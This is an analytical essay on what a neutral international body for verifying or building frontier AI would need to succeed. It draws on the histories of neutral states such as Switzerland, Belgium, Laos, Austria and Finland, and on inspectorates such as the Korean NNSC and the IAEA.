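# Neutral international bodies for building or verifying frontier AI: what they would need to succeed

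## What a neutral AI body would do and what neutrality asks of it

A neutral international body for frontier AI would be an organisation that several states set up together and none controls. It would either check how states and companies develop the most capable AI systems, or develop such systems itself on behalf of its members. So far these bodies exist only as proposals. Most of the relevant experience comes from arms inspectorates, joint scientific laboratories and states that stayed out of other countries' wars.

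*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model from data. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Frontier AI development requires hardware on an industrial scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for large-scale work at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and reports that the leading projects were nearing hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. That much hardware needs buildings and electricity, which gives an outside checker something physical to look for.

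### Why rivals might want a third party

A government may be willing to hold back its AI developers if its rivals do the same, but it cannot easily see whether they do. Baker and colleagues give the example of a carelessly secured AI system that could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state takes precautions, it weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems.

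Poor measurement makes the fear worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two governments can reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. They think this could create a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they attribute much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to the technology industry. That doubt weakens the claim that everyone already has no choice but to race, but it does less to remove the need for checking, since they think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

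Secrecy makes it hard for each side to inspect the other. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect states to worry that others will cheat in secret and that inspections will reveal state secrets to an adversary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal verification scheme as one that shows one actor that another is keeping the agreed rules while protecting the most important secrets of both. A third party could in principle inspect both sides and tell each only whether the other is complying.

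Rivals might not be able to find such a party, and there are alternatives to a neutral body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes checks inside the computing hardware as particularly attractive when no auditor has everyone's trust. Baker and colleagues leave open who should do the verifying and say it could be a government agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the intensive bilateral monitoring of the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia. But hardware checks would probably not replace joint institutions altogether, because the Board says several states would have to audit the components for hidden backdoors. Its options also include neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

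### Checking and building

Some proposals call for an international agency to regulate advanced AI. Others would concentrate the research itself in an international monopoly, like the one American plans proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Neutrality is much easier to imagine for the agency than for the monopoly.

A *verification body* checks whether developers do what they declare. In Baker and colleagues' framework, the verifier has to establish that declared training and use took place as claimed, that the resulting models have the required properties, that known data centres run nothing undeclared, and that nobody has hidden further data centres or large stocks of chips. The verifier does not need to punish violators. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council,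 and the states decide how to respond.

A *development body* would own or rent the chips, train frontier models on them and decide who may use the results. It would therefore hold the models its members compete for, and a thief who broke in could steal them. A verification body can work with much less information. If verification technology matures, it may learn little more than whether a model passed a test.

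Ho and colleagues call a builder of this kind a Frontier AI Collaborative. To serve its purpose, it has to give a broad coalition access to advanced systems, but the most powerful systems are likely to have military as well as civilian uses, and people with access may be able to copy the weights. One remedy they consider is to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. That may be prudent, but a body that excludes one of the main rivals is hard to describe as neutral between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues firmly for exclusion, on the grounds that admitting an adversary to a joint project would bring an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. It still predicts that an allied project will become a main site of arms-control-style monitoring, which suggests that rivals who will not build together might accept checks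 on each other.

In favour of building, Ho and colleagues speculate that a neutral coalition with strong technology of its own could steady an AI race, because falling behind a rival would matter less to a state that could rely on the coalition. Small neutral builders already exist. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interviewee at a research institute says competing organisations work through the institute because it sits in the middle and cannot favour any of them. But the models in that study are open, so a partner has little reason to steal them, and nobody's national security depends on who joins.

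Verification, by contrast, can be worthwhile even for a state that does not trust its rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about a single project to build highly capable AI, recommends that the US government develop verification methods alongside that project, because the government may one day want an agreement with an adversary, and such agreements will be hard to sustain without verification.

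### What neutrality means in law

Neutrality has a narrower legal meaning than everyday speech suggests. Greminger and Rickli (2023), in *Neutrality After the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, trace the law to conventions of 1856, 1907 and 1909. It applies only during wars between states, and it imposes three duties on a neutral state:

- Abstention: the state gives the belligerents no military support, whether direct (troops) or indirect (mercenaries).
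- Impartiality: whatever rules the state sets for exports of arms and military technology, it applies them equally to all belligerents.
- Prevention: the state defends its territory by any means at its disposal, so that no belligerent can use it for the war.

A state that commits itself to neutrality in peacetime as well as in war is *permanently neutral*. Customary law then also forbids it to join military alliances, since an alliance could oblige it to fight. When outside powers set up permanent neutrality by agreement among themselves, the arrangement is a *neutralisation*, and the powers that promise to uphold it are its *guarantors*. Apart from the ban on alliances, a permanently neutral state may set its peacetime policy as it likes. The aim of that policy is to convince other states that it will be able and willing to stay neutral when war comes.

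These duties bind states, but they translate fairly naturally to an AI body, which would have to adopt its own version of them by charter. Abstention would mean giving no models, inspection data or technical help to any member's armed forces. Impartiality would mean applying the same thresholds, inspection schedules and terms of access to every member. Prevention would mean stopping any member from using the body's computers, sites or staff against another, including by spying under cover of an inspection or stealing model weights. The ban on alliances would rule out funding, hosting or supply contracts that could force the body to take sides in a crisis. An inspectorate would still have to report any violation it found, and the report would hurt one side. That is compatible with impartiality, but most people would not consider it staying out of a quarrel.

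Neutrality is different from impartiality, independence and universal membership, though they often occur together. A neutral organisation does not take sides in a conflict. An impartial one applies the same rules in the same way to everyone. Independence means that no outside party can direct the organisation's decisions, and universal membership means that every state may join.

Existing organisations can have impartiality, independence or broad membership without having all three. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has broad membership and aims at impartial findings, but it is not independent of governments, which, according to Ho and colleagues, nominate its experts and approve key documents line by line. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has limited membership, but many non-members adopt its standards. Almost every state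 belongs to the United Nations, but five of them can veto the Security Council's decisions. Impartiality and independence probably matter most for a verification body. It may not need universal membership at the start, provided that the states with frontier developers take part.

Following the rules of neutrality does not guarantee that others will accept a state as neutral. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022. Greminger and Rickli, both of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argue that this broke no rule, because the law of neutrality does not regulate economic sanctions. The Russian foreign ministry still declared that Switzerland had lost its neutral status, and Russia refused Switzerland's offer to mediate.

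### Three conditions for lasting neutrality

From the Swiss record Greminger and Rickli conclude that neutrality works when the belligerents and great powers find it acceptable and useful, when the neutral state looks strong enough to deter attack, and when most of its own population supports it. For an AI body these become three conditions:

- *Domestic support* is lasting backing among the public, lawmakers and industry of the host state and of the participating states.
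- *Credible preparedness* is the visible ability and will to do the job and to resist interference.
- *Outside interest* is the benefit that powerful outsiders get from leaving the body intact.

*Swiss Neutrality Examined* (Dreyer and Jesse, 2014) explains Switzerland's success with a slightly different set of factors. The first is an armed defence rooted in national culture, with militia soldiers who keep their rifles at home. The paper calls this the negative side of neutrality, a term from the political scientist Efraim Karsh, because it means an attacker would lose more. The positive side is that Switzerland offers all parties a meeting place, banking, trade and humanitarian work. The third factor is that other states have recognised Swiss neutrality as part of law and custom since the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

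The two sets only roughly match. Armed defence, as Dreyer and Jesse use the term, combines credible preparedness with domestic support, because the culture sustains the army. The good supplied to all sides corresponds closely to outside interest. Recognition has no exact counterpart among the three conditions, though it makes punishment for a violation more likely and gets outsiders used to respecting the arrangement.

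Neither article tests its conditions against a large set of cases. Both reason mainly from Switzerland, which Dreyer and Jesse call an outlier that others will find hard to copy. Dreyer and Jesse also report that Belgium tried to apply the same attributes and failed in both world wars. It seems safer to use the three conditions to find weak points than to assume that meeting them will bring success.

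Outside interest may be the hardest of them to secure for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that proposals borrow from the IAEA, the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but that AI lacks the shared view of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Even that view did not bring atomic energy under international control.

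### When a power leaves the body alone

One inequality shows how the conditions work together. It is a simplification made here, and none of these authors proposes it. A power leaves the body alone while

G < C + S + (p × P)

where

- G is the power's gain from a violation, such as seizing the body's computers, stealing what it holds or deceiving its inspectors;
- C is the cost of overcoming the body's defences;
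- S is the value of the services that the power would lose;
- p is the probability of punishment, and P is its size.

Suppose, in invented units, that G is 10, C is 4, S is 3, p is one quarter and P is 8. The right-hand side is then 9, which is less than G, so the power benefits from the violation. If p, the probability of punishment, rises to one half, the right-hand side is 11, and the power does better to leave the body alone.

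Credible preparedness raises C. Swiss "dissuasion" in the Cold War worked this way, aiming to convince any invader that it would lose more than it gained. For a verification body, C is largely the difficulty of deceiving it. Outside interest raises S, and it also raises p and P, because a guarantor that values the services has a reason to punish whoever ends them. Recognition in law and custom raises p. Domestic support has no term of its own, but it sustains the others, because lawmakers have to renew the security budget every year and a threat of punishment is believable only if the guarantor's own public will accept the burden of carrying it out.

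With AI, the difficulty is the size of G, the gain on the left-hand side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the gains from violating an agreement may appear very large, and considers states that spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. For a development body, G also includes the model itself. Dreyer and Jesse, drawing on Jack Levy's work on deterrence, add that an attacker's interests and resolve matter more than the defender's military strength. A government that expects a decisive lead from AI might value G more highly than any defence, service or penalty could match, and it might do so by mistake because capabilities are so hard to measure.

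The formula also makes the terms look interchangeable, as if valuable services could fully make up for weak defences, whereas Greminger and Rickli list their conditions as joint requirements. Some substitution seems possible. Dreyer and Jesse's table of cases lists Ireland as unarmed during the Second World War, and its neutrality was not violated, but geography helped it.

### Where the comparison with a state may fail

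An AI body would have no territory or army of its own. Its buildings would stand in a host state, whose police and army would protect them but could also seize them. A thief could also copy its model weights over a network and leave the originals in place, which would usually be harder to notice than an invasion. To deter seizure and theft, the body would have to rely on encryption, tamper-evident equipment and the prospect of public exposure, none of which would stop a determined host.

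An AI inspectorate would also have no population that saw it as its own. In January 2023, 91 percent of the Swiss supported neutrality, and Greminger and Rickli regard it as part of the country's political identity. The inspectorate would depend on voters and legislators who have many other concerns, in countries whose interests diverge. Swiss soldiers and officials answer to one state, but the inspectorate's staff would be citizens of several, including rivals, and their home governments could pressure or reward them.

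Another difference is that a neutral state mainly needs its neighbours to stay out, while a verification body needs other countries to admit its inspectors repeatedly to places they would rather keep closed. A power can therefore cripple the body without attacking it, by refusing entry.

A charter that fixes which training runs count as dangerous could be out of date before states get used to obeying it. Swiss neutrality has had some two centuries to become established in law and custom, but frontier AI is changing quickly. The compute used to train it has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, and Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the frontier models of a year before were already outdated and widely available.

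## How guaranteed neutrality has worked for states

Great powers have neutralised only a few countries by agreement, with varied results. Switzerland has kept its neutrality since 1815. Belgium's lasted 75 years, until 1914, while Laos's began to break down within two years of the 1962 agreement. Austria is often grouped with these countries, although no outside power ever guaranteed its neutrality.

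Andisha (2015) writes in *Neutrality in Afghanistan's Foreign Policy* that, in return for the great powers' guarantee, a neutralised state may fight only in self-defence and must not make any treaty that could compromise its status.

### Switzerland

The Swiss cantons had mostly stayed out of Europe's wars since they lost the battle of Marignano in 1515, but the great powers had not formally recognised this. French troops occupied the country in 1798. Napoleon later imposed a tighter union on the cantons, bound them to France by alliance and recruited Swiss regiments for his army. After his defeat the Swiss wanted recognition, and the powers had reasons to grant it. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Switzerland's central position and mountains made it a likely object of rivalry between France, Germany and Italy. The Congress of Vienna issued a declaration on Swiss neutrality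 in March 1815, and the Treaty of Versailles renewed the recognition in 1919.

In the First World War Switzerland mobilised nearly half a million men, according to Dreyer and Jesse, and posted them on all its borders. The belligerents used the country for diplomacy, humanitarian work and trade in essential materials. The war tested Switzerland less than it tested Belgium, because Germany's plan for attacking France ran through Belgium.

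Swiss neutrality faced a harder test in the summer of 1940. France had fallen, Germany and Italy controlled most of the land around Switzerland, and none of the powers that had recognised its neutrality could have sent an army to defend it. Germany planned a full invasion but never carried it out. Some versions of the plan called for as many as 500,000 troops, according to one history that Dreyer and Jesse cite. Germany also applied economic pressure, which the Swiss could partly withstand because they had built up large stockpiles in the late 1930s. General Henri Guisan, the Swiss commander, pledged never to surrender, and the army stayed on full alert until April 1945.

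Dreyer and Jesse give several reasons why Germany did not invade Switzerland. The likely losses deterred German planners, and the war against the Soviet Union drew German forces east. Both sides also wanted what Switzerland supplied. German and Japanese envoys tried to negotiate with the Allies on Swiss soil in 1944 and 1945, and British trade with the Swiss, much of it smuggling, had reached about £1.8 million by late 1944. Because these causes operated together, we cannot tell from the Swiss case how much armed defence would have achieved alone.

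Switzerland also made concessions to the power that threatened it. In 1996 it set up an expert panel, the Bergier Commission, to examine its wartime conduct. According to Dreyer and Jesse, the commission found that Switzerland had tightened its refugee rules, asked Germany to mark the passports of Jews with a "J", and expanded its banking and trade with the Third Reich. Dreyer and Jesse conclude that the country compromised its neutrality to stay neutral. An AI inspectorate under similar pressure might survive by being lenient with its most dangerous member, while still looking intact to outsiders.

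### Belgium

Belgium had less say in its neutrality. It broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and the great powers wanted a buffer on France's northern border. In the 1839 Treaty of London, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia made Belgium permanently neutral and guaranteed the settlement.

Belgium's guaranteed neutrality held when France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Britain signed a separate treaty with each country, promising to join it in defending Belgium if the other invaded. Neither country invaded. Both had good reason to keep Britain out of the war, and they had little to gain by marching through Belgium because their armies could reach each other across their common border.

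By 1914 Germany had more to gain from violating Belgium's neutrality, because France had fortified the Franco-German border and the German army planned to go round the fortresses. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium. The Belgian government refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August. Britain declared war the same day, citing the treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality, although it also feared a German victory over France and German control of the Channel coast.

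So a guarantor did act at once, but this did not save Belgium. The country had introduced general conscription only the year before, and the forts at Liège fell in less than two weeks. Germany then occupied most of Belgium for four years. Dreyer and Jesse contrast Belgium with Switzerland, which kept up a standing defence in quiet times as well. They call this general deterrence, whereas Belgium relied on immediate deterrence, mobilising as the crisis unfolded. The Belgian public does not seem to have been the weak point, since the country rejected the ultimatum and fought.

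After the First World War, Belgium gave up neutrality and made a military agreement with France, but it returned to a neutral policy in 1936. Germany promised in 1937 to respect its territory. Dreyer and Jesse report that Belgium could field nearly 200,000 men in 1939. To protect its neutrality, Belgium refused to let British and French troops in before an attack, so they could not prepare positions there. Germany invaded on 10 May 1940, and the Belgian army surrendered after 18 days. A neutral AI body could face the same difficulty, because if it prepared its defence with one guarantor, the others would see it as partial.

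### Laos

Laos became a neutral state in the middle of a civil war. By 1960 the American-backed Royal Lao Army was fighting the communist Pathet Lao, which was backed by North Vietnam. *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accords*, an account of Laos from 1962 to 1964, describes a country that could not defend itself, whose people were divided by ethnicity and region and whose elite was corrupt and disunited. American efforts to build an anti-communist regime had collapsed, and Washington had come to think a neutral government would suit the country better. Averell Harriman, President Kennedy's chief negotiator, saw Laos and Cambodia as buffers between Thailand and Vietnam.

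In the agreement of July 1962, Laos issued a statement of neutrality, and 13 other states responded with a declaration. They promised to respect Lao neutrality, stay out of the country's internal affairs, keep it out of military alliances and set up no bases there. If anyone broke these promises, the signatories had to consult one another, but they had no duty to defend Laos. A coalition of pro-American, pro-communist and neutralist factions was supposed to govern the country.

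The coalition soon broke down and the fighting resumed. North Vietnam kept troops in Laos and used trails through the east of the country to supply its war in South Vietnam. The United States secretly armed irregular forces there and began bombing in 1964. The Pathet Lao took power in 1975.

Incomplete supervision gave outsiders a reason to keep helping their own side. In one telegram, the Department of State told the American embassy that the Lao government should not give up its right to American and French aid until a commission could supervise the whole country. The other side's backers could reason the same way, and then nobody would stop first. An AI agreement might stall similarly if each government kept its undeclared projects until inspectors could see everything.

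Outside help of this kind was also easy to hide. In 1966 the US Senate made public a study by the American scholars Cyril Black, Richard Falk, Klaus Knorr and Oran Young. According to *Neutralisation Favoured*, a newspaper report from that year, the study acknowledged the argument that neutralisation might not stop covert or indirect aggression, and might even help it succeed. Belgium's guarantors could see an army crossing a border, but in Laos the help came as advisers, weapons and porters on jungle trails, so each side could deny what it was doing. Violations of an AI agreement would probably look more like those in Laos.

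### Austria, and the guarantee that never existed

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States occupied Austria for ten years after the Second World War. President Truman's administration opposed ending the occupation by making Austria neutral, but President Eisenhower reversed that policy. The Soviet Union wanted to keep Western forces off Austrian territory, and in talks in Moscow in April 1955 Austrian leaders promised to declare their country neutral. The State Treaty of May 1955 restored Austrian sovereignty, the occupying troops left, and parliament passed the Neutrality Act in October.

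Allison's *Russia, Ukraine and state survival through neutrality* (2022), the most careful account of the legal position, explains that Austria's neutrality rested on a unilateral act of its parliament and appeared in neither the State Treaty nor any other treaty. Other states recognised the neutrality, expressly or by implication. None guaranteed it or the country's territory, because only the Soviet Union was willing to and the powers never agreed on it. Many writers nonetheless say that the four powers guaranteed Austria's neutrality. Andisha lists Austria with Belgium, Luxembourg and Laos among states whose neutrality outsiders prescribed and guaranteed. Wengler, in *The Meaning of Neutrality in Peacetime*, names Austria and Laos as the two states whose peacetime neutrality international instruments had laid down.

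A state that recognises another's neutrality accepts the status and can be expected to respect it. A guarantor also promises to act if another state violates it. If Soviet troops had entered Austria after 1955, the Western powers might well have reacted, but no guarantee of Austrian neutrality would have obliged them to.

A guarantee can also be dangerous for the state it protects. On a visit to Austria in 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared twice that his country would come to Austria's aid if it saw Austrian neutrality in danger. The Austrian government rejected this, because a power that decides for itself when neutrality is in danger can use its promise as a pretext to intervene. Moscow also claimed that, as a signatory of the State Treaty, it had a right to interpret Austria's neutrality. An AI body's charter would have to settle who decides whether the body is still neutral,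 and no single guarantor should have that power.

Austria kept modest forces. Its Neutrality Act required it to admit no foreign bases, join no alliances and defend its neutrality by all available means. According to Allison, the Soviet Union wanted the bans on bases and alliances, and the United States wanted the duty of defence. The State Treaty restricted Austrian weapons, and the two sides argued for years about what armed neutrality allowed. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968 without entering Austria, which bordered both countries. More than three-quarters of Austrians have still favoured neutrality in recent years. But no general war has broken out in Europe since 1955, so Austria's neutrality has never been tested by one, as Belgium's was.

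### Finland and the case for going without guarantors

Finland had even less formal protection than Austria. It fought the Soviet Union from 1939 to 1940 and again from 1941 to 1944, and lost territory. The Paris Peace Treaty of 1947 gave the Soviet Union a 50-year lease on a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, and limited Finland to 34,400 troops and 60 military aircraft. In 1948, Finland signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. The preamble mentioned Finland's wish to stay outside the conflicts of the great powers, but the treaty also provided for consultations if an attack threatened Finland, or the Soviet Union through Finland.

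Finland slowly built up a neutral status from this weak position. The Soviet Union left Porkkala in 1956 and soon began to describe Finnish policy as neutral, and the main Western states acknowledged Finland's neutrality in the early 1960s. Finland also trained a large army reserve, which the peace treaty did not forbid, and counted only front-line fighters towards the treaty's limit on aircraft. Allison argues that Finland's fierce resistance in the war of 1939–40 helped it remain independent, and that his cases show how much a neutral state depends on strong defences. Finland held back its views on Soviet policy to maintain its position, and many people in the West doubted that it was fully sovereign.

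Moldova shows how little a declaration can achieve without those defences. It wrote permanent neutrality into its constitution in 1994, partly in the hope that Russian troops would leave the breakaway region of Transnistria, but they stayed. Moldova had neither the means to defend its neutrality nor any outside guarantee, and Western states showed little interest when its president asked for one after 2016.

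Allison derives criteria for a possible neutral Ukraine from the cases of Austria and Finland. The basic requirement is that the threatening power cares more about keeping its rival out than about controlling the country itself. He calls this motive strategic denial. He thinks it was the main reason the Soviet Union accepted Austrian and Finnish neutrality, and that the Soviets largely tolerated both countries' Western political systems as a result. He expects Moscow to prefer neutrality written into law, but thinks the neutral state should keep control of what its status means in practice. The neutral state needs strong armed forces at a minimum, and political ties can also help, as European Union membership has helped Austria and Finland.

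Allison's view of guarantees is more qualified. Where nobody can trust the great power's word, he thinks recognition and some guarantees from other states are indispensable. But he does not expect outsiders to fight a nuclear power, so he suggests that they commit to sending arms quickly after an attack. He also warns against detailed analogies, because he cannot control for location or the particular post-war settlements, and two survivors are too small a basis for general rules.

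The previous section explained outside interest mainly by the services a neutral party provides. Strategic denial is another reason for that interest, since a power may value a neutral arrangement simply because its rival cannot use the territory. An AI body could appeal in the same way to a government that fears its rival's lead more than it hopes for its own. The body would then be easier to justify than if it had to offer every power a large positive benefit.

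### What 24 periods of neutrality show

Individual cases can mislead because countries differ in so many ways. Dreyer and Jesse provide a wider view in a table of 24 periods of neutrality, from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War. For each one they record whether the state was armed, whether anyone directly threatened it, and whether anyone violated its neutrality. They also record its position: a *buffer* lies between belligerents, and a *rim* state does not. A count of their entries gives these totals:

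| Group | Periods | Periods with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 13 |
| Directly threatened | 16 | 12 |
| Not directly threatened | 8 | 1 |
| Buffer | 12 | 9 |
| Rim | 12 | 4 |
| Armed | 20 | 13 |
| Unarmed | 4 | 0 |

Neutrality usually failed once a power had made a direct threat. The four exceptions were Switzerland and Ireland in the Second World War, and Austria and Finland in the Cold War.

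A state's position seems to matter mainly because it affects whether the state is threatened. Powers threatened 11 of the 12 buffers but only 5 of the 12 rim states. The difference is smaller among the threatened states, where 9 of 11 buffers and 3 of 5 rim states suffered a violation. An AI body that rivals set up to check each other would be a buffer by design, so it could not count on avoiding threats.

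Exposure to threats probably explains why the last two rows show a higher rate of violations for armed states than for unarmed ones. Arms almost certainly do not invite attack. Armed states faced a direct threat in 15 of their 20 periods, and they probably armed because they were exposed. The four unarmed periods belong to Costa Rica, Liechtenstein and Ireland (twice), which were mostly remote from the fighting or of little use to an attacker. Only Ireland in the Second World War faced a direct threat, and the sea lay between it and the German army. A fair test would compare armed and unarmed states under similar threats, but the table includes only one threatened unarmed state. It does show that an army does not guarantee safety, since armed states still suffered a violation in 12 of the 15 periods when they faced a direct threat.

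Dreyer and Jesse call the table illustrative and do not claim that it is complete. Several entries look doubtful:

- The Netherlands counts as violated in the period that covers Belgium's invasion in 1914, although Germany did not invade the Netherlands in that war.
- Switzerland counts as neither threatened nor violated in the Napoleonic period, although the same article describes French domination of the country.
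- Wartime Ireland appears as a buffer, while the text of the article places it on the rim.
- Switzerland appears as a rim state in the Second World War, although it lay between France and Germany when the war began.
- Turkey appears as a neutral in the Cold War, although it joined NATO in 1952.

Correcting the first four entries and leaving out Turkey does not change the overall pattern. Violations then occurred in 11 of 16 threatened periods, 8 of 12 buffer periods and 4 of 11 rim periods. Dreyer and Jesse say they took threats and violations from a dataset of military disputes between states, but that dataset begins in 1816, so the Napoleonic entries must come from another source.

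A bigger weakness is that the periods are not independent of one another. Nine of them cover the Second World War, and Germany invaded four of those states between 9 April and 10 May 1940. The table also has no column for guarantees or domestic support, so it cannot be used to test whether either one works. It records violations only as yes or no, so wartime Switzerland appears as a complete success despite the concessions that the Bergier Commission found.

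### Where the theories agree

Two older books supply much of the theory. Karsh, in *Neutrality and Small States* (1988), divides a neutral state's policy into the negative and positive components described in the previous section. According to Dreyer and Jesse, he thinks the benefits a neutral state offers can offset part of what a power would gain from aggression, but that they supplement rather than replace armed deterrence. He also examines the outside conditions of location, the balance of power and international co-operation.

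*Neutralization and World Politics* (Black and Falk, 2015, a reissue of a 1968 book written with Knorr and Young) describes neutralisation as a way to restrain and partly regulate the use of power in places that have become focal points of great-power competition. It treats the preconditions for setting up a neutral status and the later maintenance of that status as separate problems. Laos shows why this is sensible, since the powers agreed on its neutrality in 1962 and then failed to keep the agreement.

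Andisha names three conditions besides a suitable location: internal cohesion, acceptance by the regional powers, and a military capability that others take seriously. These are close to the three conditions that Greminger and Rickli draw from the Swiss record. In a later book, Andisha added undisputed borders and the absence of armed groups that operate across them. Kristian Berg Harpviken, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reviewed that book and objected that Andisha treats the conditions as too fixed. Switzerland and Austria both spent years on diplomacy to win international support for their neutrality. For an AI body, this suggests that a missing condition can sometimes be created.

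Karsh, Andisha, and Greminger and Rickli all consider outside powers and the neutral state's ability to defend itself. They differ more on public support. Andisha gives it a central place, as do Greminger and Rickli, whereas Karsh's framework centres on what the state offers, what it can defend and what surrounds it. The case of Laos supports the emphasis on cohesion, but Belgium's shows the risk of relying on it too much.

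*Neutrality* (Gärtner, 2024) argues that neutrality has always been a response to conflict and polarisation, so renewed rivalry between great powers should produce new neutrals. Andisha adds that a neutral settlement needs persistent diplomacy and a military stalemate in which the rivals have given up hope of winning outright. He bases this on two failed proposals for Afghanistan. After the Soviet invasion of 1979, Britain proposed neutralising the country on Austria's model, but Moscow and its allies in Kabul rejected the idea as a Western plot. A decade later the Kabul government proposed neutrality itself, but by then its opponents expected the government to fall. If Andisha is right, a government that believes it is about to win the AI race will have little interest in a neutral body.

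### What failed in each case, and the problem of a determined power

In 1914 Belgium lacked enough outside interest in its neutrality. Britain still wanted a neutral Belgium, but Germany, which had inherited Prussia's guarantee, now expected to gain more by breaking it. Belgium's defences were too weak to deter Germany, and only domestic support for neutrality was clearly present. The situation was similar in 1940, when Belgium had a larger army but still had nothing that Germany valued more than the route into France.

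Laos lacked all three conditions to some degree. Its people and leaders had no common commitment to neutrality, and its government could not control its own territory. Outside powers had a formal interest in Lao neutrality, but Harpviken's review notes that they supported it for different reasons. North Vietnam needed the trails, and the United States wanted to block them. In Moldova the missing condition was credible preparedness, and a Russian force was already in the country when it declared neutrality.

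Sceptics can object to these diagnoses that a determined enough great power will override all three conditions. Dreyer and Jesse give them some support, citing Hans Morgenthau's 1939 judgement that the survival of neutrals depended on the great powers' interest in protecting or violating their territory. Their own table also shows 12 violations in 16 threatened periods.

The objection seems right about Belgium in 1914, when Germany believed its whole war plan depended on the route through the country, but as a general rule it risks being circular. If we call a power determined only after it has attacked, then determined powers always attack, and we learn nothing about what might have stopped them. A power's determination also depends partly on how hard an attack would be. Germany had plans for invading Switzerland in 1940 but never thought the gain worth the troops. The Soviet Union fought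 Finland twice, met strong resistance, and settled for a neighbour that stayed out of the Western alliance. In both cases the smaller state's preparations probably helped limit a dangerous power's aims.

An AI body should therefore expect its conditions to work best against powers that are tempted but undecided. They would offer much less protection against a government that believed one theft or one hidden training run would decide the contest. A guarantee might still lead to punishment, as it did in 1914. Belgium got its territory back four years later, but guarantors could not undo the theft of a model.

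## How international inspectors have fared between rival powers

Since 1953, international inspectors have worked in Korea, Iraq, Iran, Syria and many calmer countries, checking claims that other governments did not trust. They have often measured accurately what they had access to. They have been less successful at getting anyone to act on their findings, and few kept both sides' trust for long. This section compares the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) in Korea, the IAEA, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

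| Body | Staff | Money | Inspections | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSC | At first 96 Swiss and about 300 each from Poland and Czechoslovakia | Nearly 5 million Swiss francs for the Swiss delegation up to the end of 1954 | Up to 20 teams | First meeting 5 days after the armistice |
| IAEA | About 2,500, of whom fewer than 300 are inspectors | About €150 million a year for safeguards | About 3,000 field visits a year | About 5 years from its founding in 1957 |
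| UNSCOM | Fewer than 200 at a time, most of them on loan | Roughly $25–30 million a year | About 250 missions | About 2 months from the UN resolution |
| OPCW | About 500 | About €80 million a year | 241 industrial sites in a normal year, besides weapons sites | 4 years from signature, 5 weeks from entry into force |

The IAEA and OPCW figures are rounded and come from recent years. UNSCOM could start quickly because Iraq had just lost a war. The Korean commission could also start quickly, because the Swiss had begun recruiting in 1952 and had sent an advance party to Tokyo a month before the armistice.

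### Korea: two neutrals for each side

In the Korean armistice talks, the UN Command, which led the American, South Korean and allied forces, wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The North Korean and Chinese side refused. In December 1951 it proposed inspection by countries that had stayed out of the war, and only at agreed ports of entry. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic papers, describes how the two sides negotiated over which countries to use. The UN Command proposed Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, and the other side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, so in May 1952 the other side dropped the Soviet Union and the UN Command dropped Norway.

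The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), available from the USC US-China Institute, defined a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia therefore qualified, although both were Soviet allies. They each appointed one senior officer to the commission, as did Sweden and Switzerland, and each pair of countries supplied half the officers in every inspection team. Ten teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten more stood ready to investigate reported violations elsewhere. The teams had to make sure that new troops and weapons only replaced existing ones, one for one. They had no right to examine secret features of a weapon's design.

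The inspectors did not control what happened to their findings. A report had formal standing only if the whole team agreed on it, and reports from individual members counted only as information. The inspectors reported through their commission to a separate Military Armistice Commission of ten officers, five from each side. It had no chairman and settled violations by negotiation, so a finding led to a settlement only if the belligerents agreed. Either pair of countries could also stop the inspectors' commission from acting by staying away, because it needed equal numbers from both to be present.

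In 1952 Max Petitpierre, the Swiss foreign minister, warned his colleagues that Switzerland would be the neutral of one of the warring parties. The government tried to correct this in April 1953 with a memorandum to Washington, which promised that the Swiss would act for both sides as an independent member. But the Polish and Czechoslovak members voted together and won two to one if the Swiss abstained, so the Swiss had to vote with the Swedes to restore the balance. In its first six months the commission could not agree on any joint report about war material.

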